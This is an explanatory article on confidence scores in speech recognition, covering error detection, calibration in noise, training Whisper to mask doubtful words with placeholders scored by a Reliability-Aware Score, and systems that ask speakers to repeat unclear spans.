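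As with a language model's answers, a low score can also mean that Whisper had several ways to write the same word, such as "cat" and "Cat".

The scores also miss many errors. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran 90 English recordings through Whisper and eight commercial recognisers. For each transcript they used the cut-off that found errors best, which a real system could not know in advance. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the words below the cut-off were wrong, depending on the recogniser, and those words included only 36% to 64% of the errors. The best cut-off averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so a cut-off that suits one recogniser can be useless for another.

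A word that the recogniser skips has no confidence score. Both studies left skipped words out of their calculations, so their figures overstate the share of all errors that confidence scores can detect.

#### Confident errors in noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to 400 sentences and transcribed them with the English version of Whisper medium. The noise had the rhythm and average spectrum of speech but contained no words. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio from +10 decibels, where the speech has ten times the power of the noise, to −18 decibels, where the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech. They called a token overconfident if it was wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7.

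They then tried to correct the confidence scores without changing Whisper. A small network flags tokens whose confidence is probably too high, and another sets a temperature *T* above 1 for each. Dividing a token's raw scores by *T* spreads the probability more evenly over the vocabulary, which lowers the confidence without changing the chosen word. The table shows the effect on calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

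| Signal-to-noise ratio | Overconfident tokens, before | After | Calibration error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.1 points | 3.4 points |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 5.4% | 5.7 points | 5.2 points |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 7.6% | 11.2 points | 6.1 points |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 10.2% | 24.0 points | 13.5 points |

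In the worst noise, more than a fifth of all tokens were confident mistakes, even after Huo and colleagues had removed the obvious hallucinations. The correction helped most there, but it made calibration worse when the noise was only slightly louder than the speech, probably because they had trained it on heavier noise. It also hardly improved the separation of right tokens from wrong ones. At the cut-off where wrong tokens are accepted at the same rate as right tokens are rejected, the error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. The correction is therefore of little use to a developer who tunes the cut-off on real transcripts, but it is more useful to one who wants a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance that the token is right.

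#### Training a model to score the words

A better ranking requires more information than the token's own probability. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) copied Whisper and replaced the decoder's last layer, which normally chooses the next token, with one that outputs a single score. The copy receives the recording and the finished transcript, and learns to predict whether each word is right. The table shows how often a right word got a higher score than a wrong one. The "separate module" is an earlier design that reads features from the recogniser's output.

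| Test recordings | Token probability | Separate module | Copy of Whisper tiny | Copy of Whisper large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, used in training | 86.2% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 78.3% | 79.9% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 69.4% | 73.2% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| VoxPopuli | 73.6% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Italian audiobooks | 72.8% | 70.5% | 68.2% | 85.1% |

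The large copy did best everywhere, but it requires running a second large model on every recording. The tiny copy needs far less computation and did well on most English speech, but it did worse than the token probabilities on Italian.

At the other extreme, *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) describes a network with fewer than 500 parameters that estimates confidence in each word. It uses scores from beam search, in which the recogniser keeps several candidate transcripts as it goes. For each word, the network takes five numbers as input: the word's score, its worst token rank, the score of the text before it, the score of the text after it, and its number of tokens.

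#### Whether marked words help a reader

Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while the recording played, without pausing or replaying it. They removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. The differences were not statistically significant. With the lighter underlining, people were more likely to correct the errors it marked, but they corrected no more errors overall. The underlining may have drawn their attention away from the unmarked errors.

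The transcripts were already about 94% accurate, and an editor with time to replay doubtful passages might benefit more. Confidence scores can also help people who cannot look at a screen. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), the system read transcripts aloud and altered the audio according to the recogniser's confidence. With the altered audio, people took 11% less time to listen and decide whether there was an error.

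### From refusing questions to masking words

Highlighting leaves the wrong word on the page, where a reader or another program may still use it. Huang and colleagues, from the laboratory behind RLKF and explicit knowledge boundary modelling, instead train a recogniser to write a placeholder. Each step of RLKF has a counterpart in their method:

| Step | RLKF | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| What the model answers or declines | A question | A word or a run of words |
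| How it declines | A refusal sentence | A placeholder |
| How the developer finds the knowledge boundary | Sampling several answers and checking them | Aligning a transcript with the reference |
| Where the model first sees declining | Preference pairs that contain refusals | Transcripts with placeholders over the errors |
| What scores new outputs | A trained reward model | The Reliability-Aware Score (RAS), a formula |
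| How the model learns from the scores | PPO | GRPO |

Some of these steps are easier in speech recognition. Training recordings usually come with reference transcripts, so a program can check every word without a reward model. A placeholder is also easy to recognise, whereas Xu and colleagues needed another language model to tell whether a response was a refusal and to extract the answer if it was not.

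The boundary between known and unknown words is less precise than in RLKF, which samples each question several times, because one transcript gives only a single right-or-wrong result for each word. A word that the recogniser would get right one time in five is labelled as known if it happens to be right in that transcript. R-Tuning has the same weakness because it takes one answer per question.

Unlike separate questions, the words in a transcript also depend on one another, so a wrong guess can cause Whisper to make more errors. A placeholder may prevent this by keeping the wrong guess from affecting later words.

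### The Reliability-Aware Score

RAS lines up the transcript with the reference at the lowest total cost. A substituted, deleted or inserted word costs 1, as in WER, but there is also a cheaper operation. A placeholder can stand for one or more reference words, at a cost of α for each word it covers. The score then subtracts the total cost from the number of right words and divides by the length of the reference:

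RAS = (*C* − *S* − *D* − *I* − α*P*) / *N*.

Here *C* is the number of correct words and *P* is the number of reference words covered by placeholders. The other letters mean the same as in WER. A perfect transcript scores 1, and an empty one scores −1 because every word counts as deleted.

Suppose a doctor says, "Take fifteen milligrams of the new tablet twice a day," which is ten words. The table compares three possible transcripts, with α rounded to 0.5.

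| Transcript | Right | Wrong | Masked | WER | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take fifty micrograms of the new tablet twice a day | 8 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Take [unclear] of the new tablet twice a day | 8 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Take [unclear] the new tablet twice a day | 7 | 0 | 3 | 30% | 0.55 |

Masking the wrong dose raises RAS by 0.10, although both transcripts have the same WER. Masking the correct word "of" as well lowers RAS by 0.15, because the transcript loses a correct word and is penalised for a longer gap. RAS therefore penalises over-refusal, and masking one correct word lowers the score more than masking two wrong words raises it.

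#### When a word is worth writing

The value Huang and colleagues use for α is 0.5064. If a word has probability *q* of being right, writing it adds *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, to the top of the formula on average. A placeholder adds −α. Writing the word is therefore better when

2*q* − 1 > −α, or *q* > (1 − α)/2 = 0.247.

To maximise RAS, a recogniser should write any word with more than about a 25% chance of being right. In question-answering terms, this is a penalty λ of about 0.33, so a wrong word lowers the score by a third as much as a right word raises it. The threshold is lower than RLKF's implied 50% and close to KARL's 20%.

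That setting is sensible for subtitles, where a viewer can often guess the intended word from a similar-sounding wrong one, but it is far too low for the doctor's instruction. If the recogniser assigned "fifty" a 30% chance of being right, printing it would be the better choice under RAS.

Changing α alone can't fix this as long as placeholders lose points. Any α above zero puts the threshold below 50%, so some words that are more likely wrong than right will still score better on average than a placeholder. A developer who wanted only words with at least a 90% chance of being right could keep α at 0.5064 and deduct about 14 points for a wrong word instead of 1.

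#### Where the value of α comes from

Huang and colleagues set α with a listening test in which 42 people made 980 judgements, about 23 each. α is lower if people prefer a gap to a wrong word and higher if they would rather have a doubtful guess. Basing the value on people's preferences is better than picking a round number, but reporting it to four decimal places implies more precision than 980 judgements can provide. Small changes in α don't affect the threshold much, since an α of 0.4 would put it at 30% and an α of 0.6 at 20%.

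The same preferences may not hold elsewhere. People who compare transcripts in a test don't suffer the consequences of a wrong dose or a misquoted witness, so a hospital or a court would need to decide for itself how much weight to give each kind of error.

Huang and colleagues tuned confidence cut-offs for masking words and arrived at values from 0.1 to 0.3, roughly in line with the 25% threshold. If confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, the best cut-off would be about 0.25 for every kind of recording. The tuned values vary, so a developer still has to tune the cut-off on recordings like the users' own.

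These cut-offs are also much lower than the 0.55 to 0.94 that worked best for finding errors in Kuhn and colleagues' study. Masking calls for a lower cut-off because it removes a correct word from the transcript, while highlighting one only wastes a moment of the reader's time. A transcript could therefore use both, with placeholders for the least likely words and highlighting for words between the two cut-offs. Neither would catch Whisper's worst mistakes in noise, where many wrong tokens have a probability above 0.7.

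#### How RAS differs from word error rate

RAS differs from WER even when a transcript contains no placeholders. A substituted or deleted word then loses 2 points, one for the error and one for the missing correct word. An inserted word loses only 1, because all the correct words are still there. The two measures can therefore rank transcripts differently.

| Transcript of the doctor's sentence | Errors | WER | RAS |
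|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words right, followed by "thanks for watching" | 3 insertions | 30% | 0.70 |
| "Fifty micrograms" instead of "fifteen milligrams" | 2 substitutions | 20% | 0.60 |

WER ranks the transcript with the wrong dose above the one with the invented ending, and RAS reverses that order. RAS gives the better ranking here, but its leniency towards insertions could be a problem when evaluating a recogniser such as Whisper, which tends to add phrases nobody said. A developer who compares recognisers by RAS should report insertions separately. Neither WER nor RAS can score a recording without speech.

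### Training a recogniser to write placeholders

Huang and colleagues trained Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, in two stages.

1. **Supervised training.** The original model transcribes the training recordings. A program aligns each transcript with the reference, keeps the right words and puts placeholders over the errors. The model then learns to produce these masked transcripts.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes several transcripts of the same recording, RAS scores them, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely.

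The supervised stage is necessary because, without it, a recogniser never writes a placeholder, so reinforcement learning would have none to reward. Its targets are masked transcripts, which resemble the targets Yang and colleagues used for question answering, where refusals replaced wrong answers. The model learns from these transcripts which words to hide, but not how confident it should be before it writes a word. The reinforcement learning stage teaches it this by assigning a reward to each choice.

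When rewards are ternary, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide the size of the penalty. This should matter less here because transcripts of a long sentence can receive many different scores, so the value of α should still affect training.

The published GRPO formula subtracts the group's maximum reward instead of the usual average. Suppose four transcripts score 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55. Their average is 0.61, so the usual formula gives the best transcript an advantage of about +0.09, before any division, and makes it more likely. The published formula gives it 0 and the others −0.10, −0.10 and −0.15. Training would then make the worse transcripts less likely but never directly reward the best one. This may be a misprint, so anyone reproducing the results should check the code first.

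#### What the results show

The tests used LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings, speech with added noise, and TALCS, a collection of speech that switches between Mandarin and English. Huang and colleagues report that training substantially improved reliability while accuracy remained competitive. Reinforcement learning raised RAS further than supervised training alone.

They also calculated how well the original model would score if a perfect detector masked its errors, by comparing its transcripts with the references and replacing the mistakes with placeholders. This score is an upper limit for a system that can hide words but can't recognise them any better than the original model.

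On TALCS, the trained model beat that limit after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning increased the lead. The model must have got more words right, because better masking alone can't beat the limit. For example, if the original model gets 40% of the words right, perfect masking with an α of 0.5 gives it a score of 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.10. Huang and colleagues agree that training improved recognition. The original Whisper-Tiny did poorly on mixed Mandarin and English, and it learned a good deal about such speech from the correct words left in its masked transcripts.

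The TALCS result therefore reflects both better recognition and abstention, as the gains from explicit knowledge boundary modelling did when its training also taught the task. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning Whisper-Tiny on the same recordings with complete transcripts, then masking its output with a tuned confidence cut-off. Huang and colleagues do not report an ordinary fine-tuning baseline. Such a model might do even better than the one trained with placeholders, because its training data would include the correct versions of the words that the placeholders hide.

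A second pass, with the placeholder token forbidden, would also show how many of the masked words the trained model would have got right.

### Asking the speaker about the doubtful part

A placeholder is the best a system can do with an old recording, but during a conversation it can ask the speaker to repeat the unclear words. In the doctor's case, it could ask what came between "take" and "of". A language model could also guess the missing words from the recogniser's other candidate transcripts. *Confident and Adaptive Generative Speech Recognition via Risk Control* (Damri and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) uses confidence scores to choose how many candidates to give the model, with a statistical guarantee on how much accuracy this loses compared with the best achievable result. But asking adds new evidence, which the candidates can't do because they all come from the same unclear audio.

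#### Choosing the question by the cause of the error

The right question to ask the user depends on why the recogniser failed. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perception errors, where noise or a bad connection has damaged the sound, from comprehension errors, where the sound is clear but the word or accent is unfamiliar to the recogniser. This is close to the distinction between uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model. Repeating a sentence in a quieter room can fix a perception error, but the user may need to spell an unfamiliar drug name.

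Small detectors trained on the internal activations of Parakeet, an Nvidia speech recogniser, found 58.0% of the wrong words in clear recordings of financial calls, while a confidence score based on entropy found 23.7%. With distorted audio, the figures were 52.3% and 41.6%. The confidence score did better on one of the unfamiliar test sets, where it found 75.0% of the errors and the detectors found 43.6%. In all these comparisons, both methods wrongly flagged the same share of correct words.

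Another detector looks for skipped words in stretches of audio where the recogniser wrote nothing. It found 63.4% of the skipped words when parts of the audio had dropped out, but only 20.2% when the recording had both noise and echo.

After the detectors flag an error, a language model generates questions about it for the user, for up to three rounds. This lowered WER on noisy financial calls from 17.6% to 12.1%, and on Indian-accented English from 6.1% to 4.7%. On clear recordings of people reading newspaper text, one correction by a language model, with no questions to the user, worked about as well.

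A language model and a speech synthesiser with a clear voice simulated the users in these tests. When the synthesiser imitated the original Indian accents, WER fell only to 5.2%, so about a third of the improvement came from the easier voice.

#### Predicting whether a repetition would help

In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) argue that a system shouldn't ask about every likely error. Hearing a word again won't help, for example, if the recogniser confuses it with another that sounds identical. Their method, PARDON, therefore estimates how many errors a clear repetition would fix.

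The training data come from meetings and dinner parties recorded both by distant microphones and by microphones close to each speaker. The same recogniser transcribes both recordings. Where the two transcripts differ, clearer audio would have changed the result. There are sometimes several ways to align the transcripts, so PARDON weights all the possible alignments and gives each token a probability of error instead of a definite label.

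A small network then learns to predict three numbers for each token as the person speaks: the probability *e* of an error that a repetition could fix, the probability *d* that such an error is a deletion, and the expected number ℓ of deleted words. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix at that point is

*m* = *e*[(1 − *d*) + *d*ℓ].

For example, if *e* is 0.8, *d* is 0.5 and three words are probably missing, then *m* is 0.8 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.6. The benefit of asking about a run of words is the sum of their *m* values. The system weighs this against a fixed penalty for interrupting and a smaller penalty for each repeated word. If the penalties are 2 for an interruption and 0.1 for each word, asking about four words is worthwhile when a repetition should fix more than 2.4 errors. This is why PARDON asks about short spans rather than single words.

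When the system finds an uncertain span, it quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model uses the reply to rewrite that span and cannot alter the rest of the transcript.

The next table shows the share of fixable errors that each method found when 70% of the tokens it flagged were real errors. Parashar and colleagues retrained the earlier estimators on the same labels for a fair comparison.

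| Recordings | PARDON | Best earlier trained estimator | Entropy, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 32.5% | 25.3% | 4.0% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | 39.4% | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 49.4% | 44.4% | 18.5% |
| DiPCo dinner parties | 10.0% | 2.5% | 11.0% |

PARDON did best on three of the four collections but still missed at least half of the errors at this level of precision. On DiPCo, which had only 0.7 hours of training audio, it did slightly worse than untrained entropy. Training it on CHiME-6 instead raised its result on DiPCo to 24.4%, so a developer with few recordings can train on a larger collection of the same kind.

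On the AMI meetings, asking for repetitions removed 23% of the word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the replies, and 16% when the replies came from the close microphones, which also picked up hesitations and other speakers. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking anything removed 6%. When the same system used Peng and colleagues' detectors instead of PARDON's, it needed more interruptions and more repeated words to match these reductions. This comparison left out their comprehension detector because it targets errors that a clear repetition would not fix.

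The system has to interrupt the speaker often to achieve this improvement. Parashar and colleagues measure the burden on the speaker as the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word, and the 23% reduction required a burden of 6. With spans of at most six words, that means roughly five interruptions a minute, which few people would tolerate in a meeting. A burden of about 2 was enough to do better than the language model's corrections.

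No real speakers took part, so the tests don't show how people would respond to the questions. Speakers might paraphrase, correct only part of the span or lose their train of thought. Parashar and colleagues also warn that people whose accents are rare in the training data may be interrupted more often than others, but have not yet measured this.
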